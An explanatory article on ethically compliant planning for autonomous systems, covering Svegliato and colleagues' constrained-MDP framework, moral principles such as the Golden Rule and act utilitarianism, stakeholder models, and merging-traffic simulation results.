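# Justin Svegliato's later work on ethically compliant planning: stakeholders and partial observability

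## What did the original framework do, and what did it leave out?

Ethically compliant planning is a method for building robots and other autonomous systems that do a task as well as they can without breaking a moral requirement, which their developers state separately from the task. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, presented it in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in 2021. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award there, according to UMass' *Research* page. Svegliato and his coauthors have since built on its definitions to extend the method twice, first to the people a system affects and then to robots that cannot see their whole situation.

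### Planning as a Markov decision process

The framework starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and the probability of starting in each state. The agent always knows which state it is in.

For example, suppose a car is about to drive one mile of city street with a limit of 25 miles per hour. Foot traffic is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. The car sees how heavy the traffic is, then picks a low, normal or high speed of 15, 25 or 35 miles per hour. (The probabilities and speeds come from the original simulations; the one-mile street is an illustration.) The mile then takes 240, 144 or 103 seconds, and the reward is minus that time.

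A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Its value function gives the expected total reward from each state onward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the policy "always drive fast" has a value of −103 everywhere. The policy "normal speed in light traffic, low speed in heavy" has a value of −144 once the car detects light traffic, −240 once it detects heavy traffic, and about −163 before it detects either. A planner that maximizes value will therefore speed past the crowd every time, because the model includes no penalty for doing so.

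### Keeping ethics out of the reward

Svegliato and colleagues had two objections to discouraging dangerous driving by deducting from the reward. First, small changes to a reward function can produce large and unpredictable changes in behaviour. In the street example, deducting 136 seconds for driving at normal or high speed in heavy traffic changes nothing, because speeding still scores higher than driving slowly, but deducting 138 seconds changes the policy completely. Second, a single reward combines two things with no common unit. Somebody has to decide how many seconds a frightened pedestrian is worth, and that decision is hard to inspect once it is part of the reward.

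Their alternative, the ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS), has a separate part for each job. A decision-making model, here an MDP, describes the task and contains no ethics. An ethical context holds the information needed to judge a policy morally, such as a list of forbidden states. A moral principle, written ρ, is a test that classes each policy as moral or immoral given that context. The system then solves

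maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

where V^π is the value function of policy π. The ethical context and the moral principle together make up an ethical framework, a rough approximation of some theory from moral philosophy.

Because the parts are separate, a developer can replace one without changing the other. The authors' open-source library, Morality.js, has example code on npm's *morality* page. The code builds a grid-world agent and an ethics object from a list of three forbidden cells, then passes both to one solving function.

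The test applies to whole policies, whereas an earlier design, the "ethical governor", permits or prohibits each action as it comes up, looking one step ahead. An ECAS can therefore give up a fast road early on because that road leads somewhere the system should not go.

Most of this was already in a two-page paper from 2020, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein. The paper called the same construction a "moral autonomous system" and demonstrated it on a simulated library robot with two duties, to keep quiet and to respect people's personal space. The robot took a longer path than it would have without these duties, which lowered the value by 12.7 units, or 15.2%.

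The price of morality is the largest loss of task value, over all states, that results from obeying the moral principle. Suppose a rule for the one-mile street always forbids high speed and also forbids normal speed in heavy traffic. The best remaining policy loses 41 seconds if traffic is light, 137 if it is heavy, and 60 on average before the car observes the traffic, so the price of morality is 137 seconds. A follow-up paper by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, defended taking the maximum, arguing that a mean or a median could hide a few badly affected states.

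An ECAS is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle, and unrealizable otherwise. When a system is unrealizable, Svegliato and his coauthors advise reconsidering its moral implications, and changing the model or the ethical context only if that seems safe.

### Turning a principle into a constraint

Checking every policy is feasible only for tiny problems, since the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The original framework instead represents a policy by its occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the system takes action a in state s. For "always drive fast" on the one-mile street, again without discounting, the measure is 0.8 for speeding in light traffic and 0.2 for speeding in heavy traffic.

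Occupancy measures are useful because the expected total reward is just a weighted sum of them. If R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, planning becomes

maximise Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to Σ μ(s′, a′) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a) for every state s′, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, γ is the discount factor, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The left-hand sum runs over the actions available in s′. The equation requires visits to a state to equal starts in that state plus discounted arrivals. The equation is linear in μ, so standard linear programming algorithms such as the simplex method apply. The policy's probability of choosing a in s is μ(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s.

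The developer adds a moral principle as another condition on μ. For example, to forbid speeding in heavy traffic, the developer requires the occupancy of that state and action to be zero. As long as the conditions are linear, the problem stays a linear program. The authors expected that theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism might need nonlinear conditions, which require other solvers, and they left both theories to future work.

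### The three ethical frameworks

The 2021 paper has three frameworks, all of them deliberate simplifications.

Divine command theory holds that an action is right or wrong according to whether a divine authority commands or forbids it. In the framework, the theory's ethical context is a set of forbidden states, and a policy complies only if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one.

Under virtue ethics, an action is right if a virtuous person would do it in a similar situation. The ethical context is a set of recorded trajectories by moral exemplars, such as careful human drivers. In each state, the policy may only take an action that an exemplar took in that state.

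Prima facie duties, a theory from the philosopher W. D. Ross, recognises several duties that can conflict and that may outweigh one another. The developer lists the duties, sets a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and picks a tolerance τ, which says how much neglect is acceptable overall. A policy passes if

Σ d(s) J^π(s) ≤ τ

where J^π(s) is the penalty that policy π can expect to accumulate from state s onward. In words, the expected cumulative penalty must be at most the tolerance. (J^π adds up penalties without a discount, whereas occupancy measures discount later steps, so the linear constraint in the paper counts late neglect for somewhat less than the definition does.)

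This last framework limits the total expected penalty rather than prohibiting particular acts. Suppose speeding on the one-mile street carries a penalty of 1 in light traffic, driving at normal or high speed in heavy traffic carries a penalty of 5, and the tolerance is 1. Always speeding has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, which exceeds the tolerance. The best permitted policy speeds whenever traffic is light, which adds 0.8, and one time in five when traffic is heavy, which adds 0.2. The total is exactly 1, so the policy satisfies the principle, though a developer who chose those numbers may not have intended it.

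The example also shows that the contrast with reward editing is not so sharp. With a single linear constraint, there is always some penalty weight at which the constrained optimum is also a best policy for the blended reward. On this street it is about 27 seconds per unit of penalty. But at that weight, speeding and crawling past the crowd score equally, so the planner has no reason to prefer the one-in-five mix to any other. At a slightly different weight, it always speeds or never does. The weight also depends on the length of the street and the speeds available. A tolerance stays the same when the map changes, and the developer can state it without solving the problem first.

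### Evidence from simulations and seven experts

Svegliato and his coauthors tested the frameworks on a simulated car that crosses a small city of streets, county roads and highways. They reported the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the optimal amoral policy, which ignores ethics. A state is "hazardous" if the car is at high speed and "inconsiderate" if it is at normal speed in heavy foot traffic. The "cautious" exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. The "proactive" exemplars also avoid highways and places crowded with students.

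| Framework and setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command, hazardous states forbidden | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Divine command, inconsiderate states forbidden too | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Virtue, cautious exemplars | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Virtue, proactive exemplars too | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

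Stricter settings reduce performance more, as they should. The stricter divine command setting and the cautious exemplars reduce it by the same amount, presumably because both leave the car with the same best way to drive. Two theories that philosophers regard as quite different can therefore produce the same behavior once a developer has encoded them. The loss also depends heavily on the map. It jumps to 94% on the second task because the exemplars' preferences rule out the direct route. These experiments check that the solver respects its constraints in a world that matches its model exactly, so they are not evidence about driving on real roads.

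The user study bears more directly on the case against editing rewards. Seven planning and robotics experts, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics, each programmed the same moral requirements in two ways, in random order. They edited the reward function in one task and filled in the ethical context of the duties framework in the other. The requirements were that the car never drive at high speed in heavy traffic, and that it drive at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once in expectation.

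With the duties framework, every expert's policy was optimal and used exactly the one permitted violation. With reward editing, most policies were either fast but broke the requirements or slower than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the framework and 45 minutes without it.

Seven people is a small sample. The requirement also suited the framework, because "at most once in expectation" is effectively a penalty and a tolerance, and reward weights tend to overshoot or undershoot such a target. The result is some evidence that developers who can state a requirement as a budget do better to enter it as one. A vaguer requirement, such as driving considerately, might not have produced the same gap.

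### Stated limits and two gaps

In the paper's ethics statement, Svegliato and colleagues cautioned that a compliant system can still do harm if its decision-making model, ethical framework or ethical context misrepresents the world or the values of the people concerned. They suggested that developers might handle conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy several moral principles at once, though each added principle can only shrink the set of acceptable policies and may leave none.

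Svegliato and his coauthors also wanted developers to disclose the moral requirements they had built in. If a car takes account of pedestrians but ignores wildlife, its developers should say so in the owner's manual. Developers still have to choose the ethical theory and its settings themselves, and Svegliato and his coauthors warned them against picking a system because it is easy to implement.

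None of the three frameworks models the affected parties individually. The driving simulations represent pedestrians only by a level, "light" or "heavy", with no individual positions, goals or welfare, so the system cannot determine who loses from a policy or by how much. In a follow-up presented later in 2021 at AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Nashed and colleagues wrote that theories that weigh several agents at once, such as utilitarianism, had "yet to be explored". They added explicit models of the moral community, the set of agents whose welfare counts when the system decides.

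The other gap is the MDP's assumption that the agent always knows its state. The simulated car never mistakes a crowd for an empty pavement, but a real one could, because its sensors are noisy. The 2020 and 2021 papers both mentioned that a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only incomplete or noisy observations, could replace the ordinary one, but neither worked out how this would affect the moral principle. *Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability*, by Qingyuan Lu, Svegliato, Nashed, Zilberstein and Stuart Russell, addresses that question. Nashed's *Selected Publications* lists it under ICRA 2024, the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation.

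## How can a planner take account of the people it affects?

Nashed and colleagues borrow the idea of a moral community from philosophers, who disagree about whose welfare counts. Many utilitarians include every conscious or sentient being, social contract theorists include those the contract represents, and some writers have argued for including inanimate things. Nashed and colleagues take no side and formally define the moral community as a list of agents, I = {1, 2, …, N}, which the developer chooses.

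### Communities that nobody wrote down

According to Nashed and colleagues, every decision-making system with an ethical component has a moral community, even if its developers never thought about one. For example, a self-driving car's duty to stay in its lane protects the driver, the passengers and other motorists. It may do little for cyclists, pedestrians, road workers, a van that has stopped to unload or an ambulance trying to get through. It can even work against them, since a car often has to cross the line to give a cyclist room. The developer was thinking about lanes and did not choose to exclude these people.

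The paper's remedy is a moral community model, which describes the members one by one:

M = {(S₁, V₁), (S₂, V₂), …}

For each modelled agent i, S_i is the set of states that agent can be in, and the value function V_i gives how good each state is for that agent. For a car waiting to merge, S_i might record its lane and its place in the queue, and V_i might be minus the number of time steps it expects to wait.

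An ECAS is inclusive if its ethical context models every member of the moral community, selective if it models only some of them, and exclusive if it models none. The three frameworks in the original paper are all exclusive.

A planner counts as "inclusive" if it models everyone on the developer's list, so an inclusive planner can still ignore people the developer left out. Nashed and colleagues use a running example in which two lanes of traffic merge into one, and for simplicity they list only other motorists. A car that models all of those motorists is inclusive by definition, even if it ignores cyclists. Nashed and colleagues still expect developers to forget fewer people when they have to name and model each one. This seems plausible, though they did not test it on developers.

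The taxonomy also sorts systems by what they model about other agents. A state-aware system models the states others can be in. A value-aware system also models how good those states are for them, and a transition-aware system models how its own actions change the others' states. The most integrated models amount to planning for all the agents jointly, which Nashed and colleagues consider the most accurate option but usually far too computationally demanding.

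### The Veil of Ignorance

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of a society as if they did not know their own place in it. To approximate this, Nashed and colleagues use the fact that a state in an MDP is often a combination of separate factors, such as a car's lane and its position in the queue. The developer picks some factors to veil. Two states then match if they agree on every factor outside the veil. A policy π satisfies the Veil of Ignorance principle if

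|V^π(s) − V_i(s_i)| ≤ τ for every modelled agent i and every matching pair of states s and s_i

where τ is the tolerance. In words, once we ignore the veiled facts, the system may not be much better or worse off than anyone else in the same position.

Suppose our car is second in the lane with right of way and will wait 2 steps at best, while a car that is second in the other lane expects to wait 5. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the developer veils the lane, the two states match. Their values are −2 and −5, a gap of 3, so a tolerance of 2 rules out the policy.

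The comparison requires every factor that describes another agent to be one of the system's own factors too. This is easy when the system and the other agent are both cars, but awkward when the other agent is a pedestrian.

The other agents' values are fixed inputs, so the system can close the gap only by changing its own value. If our car lets somebody in and waits 3 steps, the gap falls to 2 and the policy passes. Oddly, the policy also passes if the car stops for one step for no reason. Critics of egalitarianism call this "levelling down".

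There is a further problem in the step from principle to program. For this principle Nashed and colleagues use the "primal" form of the linear program, whose variables are state values V_s instead of occupancy measures. The solver minimizes Σ d(s) V_s, subject to

V_s ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V_s′] for every state s and action a, summed over s′

These inequalities keep every V_s at or above the best value that an amoral policy could reach. In the example, V_s cannot fall below −2, so there is no solution if V_s must also lie within 2 of −5. But letting one car in would make V_s −3, which satisfies the principle. A developer who adds the veil constraint to this program, as the paper's list of constraints suggests, can therefore get the answer "unrealizable" even when a compliant policy exists.

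### Predicting what an action does to someone else

The Veil of Ignorance compares positions but does not model how the system's actions affect others. To capture these effects, Nashed and colleagues add two functions for each modelled agent.

The correspondence function p_i(s, s_i) is the probability that agent i is in state s_i when the system is in state s. If our car is at the front of the left lane, for example, the probability that another car is there is zero. The impact function f_i(s, s′, s_i, s_i′) is the probability that the system's move from s to s′ will cause agent i to move from s_i to s_i′. If our car merges successfully, each car behind it moves up one place.

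With these functions the planner can calculate how well off agent i is now and how well off it will be after an action. The current expected value is

C_i(s) = Σ p_i(s, s_i) V_i(s_i), summed over s_i

and the future expected value, if the system takes action a, is

F_i(s, a) = Σ p_i(s, s_i) T(s, a, s′) f_i(s, s′, s_i, s_i′) V_i(s_i′), summed over s_i, s′ and s_i′.

Suppose our car has right of way and agent A is waiting in the other lane. Our car can ALLOW A to merge or CONTINUE. A is equally likely to be in a place worth −2 or −4, so A's current value is −3. ALLOW moves A from either place to one worth a point more, which gives ½(−1) + ½(−3) = −2. CONTINUE leaves A a point worse off in either case, which gives −4.

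Nashed and colleagues suggest that these functions could also be useful after an accident. People often judge an act partly by what the person intended or foresaw, and an investigator could inspect a transition model to see which consequences the system had predicted. But if a developer left an effect out of the model, the system would appear not to have foreseen it.

### The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism

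The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. In the paper's version, a policy passes if

C_i(s) − F_i(s, π(s)) ≤ τ for every state s and every modelled agent i

so no action may lower any agent's expected value by more than the tolerance. This is closer to a rule against harming people than to the traditional maxim. It measures harm by the other agent's values and never asks what the system would want in that agent's place.

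Act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. In the paper's version, a policy passes if

Σ F_i(s, π(s)) ≥ max over a of Σ F_i(s, a) − τ for every state s, with both sums over the modelled agents

so the total value for the others must come within the tolerance of the best total available.

Adding a second agent, B, to the illustration shows how the two principles differ. B is behind our car and also has a current value of −3. Letting A in delays B slightly, and driving on helps B.

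| | A | B | Total | Largest individual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | −3 | −3 | −6 | |
| After ALLOW | −2 | −3.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 (B) |
| After CONTINUE | −4 | −2 | −6 | 1 (A) |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the Golden Rule permits only ALLOW, because A loses a full point under CONTINUE. Act utilitarianism permits both actions, because the total after CONTINUE is exactly 0.5 below the best. Our car will then choose whichever is better for its own task, presumably CONTINUE, and A will lose twice as much as the Golden Rule permits anyone to lose.

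At a tolerance of 0.4, the Golden Rule permits neither action. Since the principle must hold in every state, this one junction makes the system unrealizable. Act utilitarianism now permits only ALLOW, even though B loses 0.5, because A gains more. Some action always has the highest total, so this principle can never rule out every action.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ECAS, which may have no moral solution, with its own method, which looks for the least objectionable policy available. This problem can arise in ECAS under the Golden Rule and the Veil of Ignorance, but not under act utilitarianism. A car already in traffic has to do something, so a developer who uses the Golden Rule needs to find, before the car is on the road, any junctions where no policy satisfies the rule.

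Kolker and colleagues also criticize the widespread reliance on expected utility in machine ethics, and their objection applies to both principles here. B's loss of 0.5 could be a certain short delay or a 1% chance of losing 50 points in a collision. The Golden Rule protects each individual based on their average outcome, so it treats the two alike.

Act utilitarianism also has a problem with units, because adding A's and B's values makes sense only if a point means the same thing for both. The sum therefore faces the same objection as a blended reward, although it at least keeps people's welfare separate from the task. When the scales differ, Nashed and colleagues suggest normalizing each agent's value function and multiplying by a tolerance between 0 and 1 instead of adding one. But normalizing is itself a moral decision. If the best and worst cases are equally far apart for everyone, a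 commuter with a minute at stake counts as much as a patient in an ambulance.

The sum also leaves out the passengers in our own car. Their time counts in the task reward, but a utilitarian would count it in the sum too. To include it, a developer has to add the passengers to the moral community.

### What the planner leaves out

Nashed and colleagues avoid the nonlinear constraints that, according to the original paper, utilitarianism might need. They simplify the problem by fixing the other agents' value functions in advance and judging each action only by its effect on the next step. Whether an action is permissible in a state then does not depend on the rest of the policy, so the planner can identify every impermissible state-action pair beforehand and set its occupancy measure to zero, μ(s, a) = 0. The problem stays a linear program, and the system still plans many steps ahead using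 the permitted actions.

The fixed value functions contain some foresight, because V_i(s_i′) covers everything agent i expects after the next step. But those expectations come from a model made before the system chose its policy. In the merging example, Nashed and colleagues assume that other drivers share the car's goal and give them the value function of an amoral policy. If the car often gives way, these value functions underestimate the other drivers' prospects, and the planner does not update the functions.

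Judging one step at a time also means the Golden Rule's tolerance applies separately to each step. With a tolerance of 0.5, a policy could impose a loss of 0.5 on the same driver at ten successive steps and still satisfy the rule. The duties framework in the original paper instead limited the expected total.

The Golden Rule does not count some delays because the future expected value omits the reward that agent i collects during the step itself. Suppose each car loses one point per step until it merges, without discounting. A car three steps from merging has a value of −3. If our car holds it up and it is still three steps away one step later, its value is still −3, so the Golden Rule counts no loss even at zero tolerance. Act utilitarianism avoids this error because it compares actions. If our car had given way, the other car's value would have been −2, and the total would include that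 one-point difference.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) also treats other agents as following fixed policies and measures their welfare with value functions. But it multiplies that welfare by a "caring coefficient" and adds it to the system's reward instead of imposing a constraint. In one example, Alice loses 20 points when someone walks on her flowers. A robot that ignores her welfare cuts through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it walks around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which makes another agent, Bob, take the longer way too.

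This alternative has no moral test that could rule out every policy. It also handles uncertainty about what people want, because Alamdari and colleagues use a probability distribution over possible value functions, whereas Nashed and colleagues give each agent only one. The drawback is that it trades ethics off against the task, which Svegliato and his coauthors wanted to avoid, so a large enough gain on the task will always outweigh the flowers.

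### What it costs to compute

Joint planning would remove the need for fixed value functions, but the problem grows very quickly with the number of agents. If five cars can each be in 100 states, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations, whereas separate models of the four other cars have only 400 states in total. Planning is harder still when each agent sees only part of the situation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for two or more such agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even when they all share one goal. Algorithms can solve an ordinary single-agent MDP in polynomial time, but none can solve this problem in polynomial time in general, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time.

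Nashed and colleagues give upper bounds on the number of computations needed to generate the constraints for each principle. In the table, n is the number of states the system can be in, m is the average number of states for each modelled agent, k is the number of modelled agents, a is the number of actions and v is the number of veiled factors. The last column shows each bound for n = m = 100, k = 4, a = 2 and v = 1.

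| Principle | Upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veil of Ignorance | nkm(v + 2) | 120,000 |
| Golden Rule | ank(m + 3nm² + 4) | 2.4 billion |
| Act utilitarianism | an(3aknm² + 3) | 4.8 billion |

The Veil of Ignorance takes little computation because the planner only compares pairs of states. For the other two principles, it has to go through every combination of the system's next state and each agent's current and next states. Doubling both n and m therefore multiplies the computation by about 16, compared with 4 for the Veil of Ignorance. Act utilitarianism has an extra factor of a because the bound assumes that the planner recalculates the totals for all actions each time it checks one. A program that stored the totals for each state would avoid most of this recalculation.

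In practice most transitions are impossible, and the planner can skip a calculation as soon as it reaches a zero probability. Nashed and colleagues generated policies in under a second with four modelled agents and about 100 states per agent.

All three bounds grow in proportion to k, the number of people, if n, the number of states, stays fixed. But a system often has to keep track of the people it models, which increases n as well. If each new person adds a factor with 10 possible values to the system's own state, n increases tenfold, and the bounds for the Golden Rule and act utilitarianism increase about a hundredfold.

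Developers can make planning less demanding by using coarser models or modelling fewer people, but Nashed and colleagues warn that either may make the system perform worse. It is hard to know in advance who would be affected. Two years later, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) wrote in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* that the field had essentially no systematic method for predicting how a change to a decision-making model affects stakeholders, even within a single application.

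## What did the stakeholder experiments show, and what limits did the authors draw?

Nashed and colleagues tested all three principles in a simulation of two lanes merging into one, as happens when roadworks close a lane. They wanted to see which behavior each principle permits, not to find the best one, and they regard all three as equally plausible in advance.

### The merging simulation

Every car in the simulation has the same model, in which a state records whether the car is moving, which lane it is in, its place in the queue and how many cars in each lane have yet to merge. A car loses 1 point for each time step until it reaches the single lane. Cars in one lane tend to get through sooner than cars in the other, and a lane that is already moving has an advantage over one that has stopped.

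A car with right of way can ALLOW a car from the other lane to merge, or it can CONTINUE, merging itself and keeping the other car out. A car that ignores ethics always chooses CONTINUE. Nashed and colleagues point out that whether ALLOW is the ethical choice depends on the state and the principle.

To compare policies, they gave each lane two positions, so a car has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 possible states. They argue that longer queues would add no new kind of decision. To measure computing time, they used up to seven positions per lane, which meant 14 cars with over 1,700 states each.

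### Tolerances and policies

Each principle produced the following policies as the tolerance increased. A mixed policy chooses ALLOW in some states and CONTINUE in others.

| Principle | No policy | Always ALLOW | Mixed | Always CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | below 0.50 | never | never | from 0.50 |
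| Veil over the lane | below 1.69 | never | never | from 1.69 |
| Veil over whether the car is moving | below 1.50 | never | never | from 1.50 |
| Veil over both | below 1.78 | never | never | from 1.78 |

(The rows for the veil leave out policies that choose actions at random.)

Act utilitarianism gave the widest range of policies, which Nashed and colleagues consider useful for exploring the trade-offs in a problem. The Golden Rule permitted the amoral policy at a tolerance of less than half a point, but its tolerance is on a different scale from act utilitarianism's because it applies to each driver's loss rather than the total. The Golden Rule also leaves out some delays that act utilitarianism counts.

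The veil produced either no policy or the amoral one. This follows from the paper's linear program, which keeps our car's values at or above the amoral ones. Since every other car has the amoral value function, the program has a solution only if the tolerance is at least the biggest gap between two matching states, and that solution is the amoral policy. On this reading, 1.69 is the largest advantage, in points, that one lane gives over the other. The experiment measured this inequality but did not make any car give way.

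Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that the veil is often too restrictive. The number of states it constrains grows exponentially with the number of veiled factors. Developers could be more selective about which states to compare, but that would make the connection to Rawls's idea tenuous.

### When no policy passes

Nashed and colleagues consider it a benefit that an ECAS can be unrealizable. If the solver finds no policy, the developers have reason to rethink their technical approach and ask whether an autonomous system is right for the job. In the accident variant, at least one state has no action that is safe enough for the other drivers, so the solver returns no policy rather than a dangerous one. Act utilitarianism always yields a policy, but Nashed and colleagues warn that it may be unfit for use because nothing limits how badly the car does at its own task.

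This benefit depends on what the developers do next. In the accident variant, they could raise the tolerance until the solver returned a solution, which would happen at 0.50. Because a single tolerance applies to every state, that value would also permit CONTINUE everywhere, and the driving would be the same as without the Golden Rule.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues take a similar view of failure. They describe a process for turning these norms, abbreviated SLEEC, into rules that software can check. They call halting "a valid and necessary outcome" if the people involved cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities.

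Their process also helps developers find conflicts between rules. In one example, a care robot must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but must not call them for a few minutes after a fall if the user declines help. If the alarm sounds soon after such a fall, the robot cannot obey both rules. A checking tool finds the conflict, and the developers can shorten the ban. Developers who use the Golden Rule could find similar conflicts by listing the states in which every action is impermissible.

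The planner that Kolker and colleagues designed to find the least objectionable policy can also handle several conflicting moral theories. It uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which judges a decision from the viewpoint of each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against a policy if, according to one of the theories, another policy could have turned out better and had better prospects from the start. The policy's "non-acceptability" is the total probability of such outcomes.

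In their example, Hal has diabetes and has lost his insulin. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals insulin from his neighbor Carla, the expected number of deaths falls from 0.84 to 0.5, but he breaks a rule against theft. When utilitarianism and the rule rank equally, the planner chooses waiting. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because every outcome in which Hal dies is open to objection, while stealing has a non-acceptability of 1, because every outcome involves theft. In a longer version with different risks, the planner chooses stealing.

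A score above zero indicates a moral dilemma, so developers get a warning along with the policy. The longer version has only 286 combinations of state and time, and planning took about 44 to 59 milliseconds. But Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory needed to grow exponentially, and they recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

### Tolerance and the price of morality

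Under act utilitarianism, the policy sometimes changed as the tolerance increased, but the price of morality stayed the same.

This can happen because the price is the loss in the worst-affected state. For example, if giving way costs our car 3 points at one junction and 1 point at another, the price is 3. A tolerance that lets the car drive on at the second junction saves it a point there, but the price is still 3. (Under act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, the price cannot rise with the tolerance, because a higher tolerance only adds permitted actions.)

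Nashed and colleagues prefer constraints to editing the reward, but they concede that it is still hard to predict exactly which policy a principle will produce. The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism shared only one policy, always CONTINUE, so a developer could not have adjusted the tolerance of one principle to get the other's remaining policies.

### Replacing the models with guesses

The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism both rely on correspondence functions, which estimate where the other cars are, and impact functions, which estimate how our car's moves affect them. Nashed and colleagues tested how much these estimates matter by replacing them with uniform guesses, which treat every possibility as equally likely.

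With uniform impact functions, both principles produced a policy of always choosing CONTINUE at every tolerance, even zero. A uniform impact function cannot distinguish the effects of ALLOW from those of CONTINUE. With uniform correspondence functions, act utilitarianism produced mixed policies up to a tolerance of 23.43, compared with 3.80 before. The Golden Rule produced no policy below a tolerance of 60.

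The failure of the impact functions is more worrying because nothing alerts the developer to it. With a useless impact model, the car formally satisfies the strictest version of the Golden Rule but drives as if it had no ethical constraints. With a useless correspondence model, the Golden Rule at least yields no policy until the tolerance is very high.

The test covers only complete ignorance, though. A real developer is more likely to have estimates that are somewhat wrong, and the experiment does not show how wrong they can be before the car's behavior changes. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett later described a general technique that could help by testing one policy under many assumptions about how the world responds to actions.

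### Computing time

Generating the constraints took about the same time for the Golden Rule and act utilitarianism, and much less for the veil. The upper bound on computations for the Golden Rule rises from about 650 million with two positions per lane to about 870 trillion with seven. The actual times were far lower than the bounds suggest because the program could skip the many impossible transitions.

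A queue is a favorable case because a car in it can do little except stay put or move forward. Pedestrians crossing a square have many more possible next positions, so a planner that modelled them would skip less.

### Who writes the models

Engineers have much more work to do when they must explicitly model other people as well as their own system. The Golden Rule makes this somewhat easier because it applies to each person separately, so a team can add people one at a time. Act utilitarianism adds everyone's values together, so changing the model of one person can affect every decision.

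Nashed and colleagues also say that some of the work requires expertise from outside AI. Developers will often need members of the affected communities to tell them who has a stake in a decision. Finding out what those people value takes discussions with them, perhaps with social scientists as mediators. Nashed and colleagues doubt that crowdsourcing can replace these discussions. They consider the results of the Moral Machine, a large online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, too general for any particular application.

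In 2023, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett reported that developers of such planners still did not generally involve the full range of stakeholders. They cite both 2021 ECAS papers as examples of constraint-based methods, which they credit with making moral assumptions explicit in a form that non-experts can discuss. But they consider finding the right constraints about as hard as choosing a definition of fairness, with no option clearly best.

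Other researchers have worked on how to write the rules. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) built a prototype in which a language model drafts rules from broad principles such as privacy. A person then reviews the rules, ranks them and gives them to a planner.

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation center. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, for example, the robot must explain why the patient cannot eat yet. But if the patient's glucose is low, it must give them an approved snack and inform the nurse. Separate software monitors the situation and overrides the robot's plans when a rule requires it. In all 750 simulated test cases, the software issued the correct instruction, with an average delay of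 76 milliseconds. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues do not discuss ECAS. Their software responds to conditions as they arise, whereas an ECAS plans ahead and can avoid a bad situation. One advantage of their approach is that developers can change the rules while the robot is running.

The 750 test cases show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. To assess the rules themselves, the team relied on interviews with four academics who had published on SLEEC methods. The academics disagreed about one rule, which stops the robot from sharing medical data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, and one thought it merely reflected a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete.

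### Approximations that nobody records

The three principles and the models of other people are both simplified, the principles from ethical theories. Nashed and colleagues distinguish such design choices from approximations in an algorithm. If a planner saves time by finding a nearly optimal policy, mathematicians can study the error, because everyone agrees on what the planner was supposed to maximize. There is no such standard for judging what a developer leaves out of the model. That choice may depend on intuition, and users rarely hear about it.

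Their example is a meal planner that optimizes nutrition. Its model may leave out allergies, religious rules, taste, cost, cooking skills and whether the user also has to feed a family. The algorithm can then find the best menu under that model and still produce meals the user cannot eat.

Nashed and colleagues argue that in ethics such omissions are approximations with an expected loss, because the people who judge the result know about the missing variables. Developers usually think of the omissions as simplifications. The researchers suggest cataloguing what models tend to omit, including whether the missing variables are hard to measure or describe social groups. For small problems, a team could also start with the fullest model it can build and remove parts one by one, so that others can see and criticize each omission.

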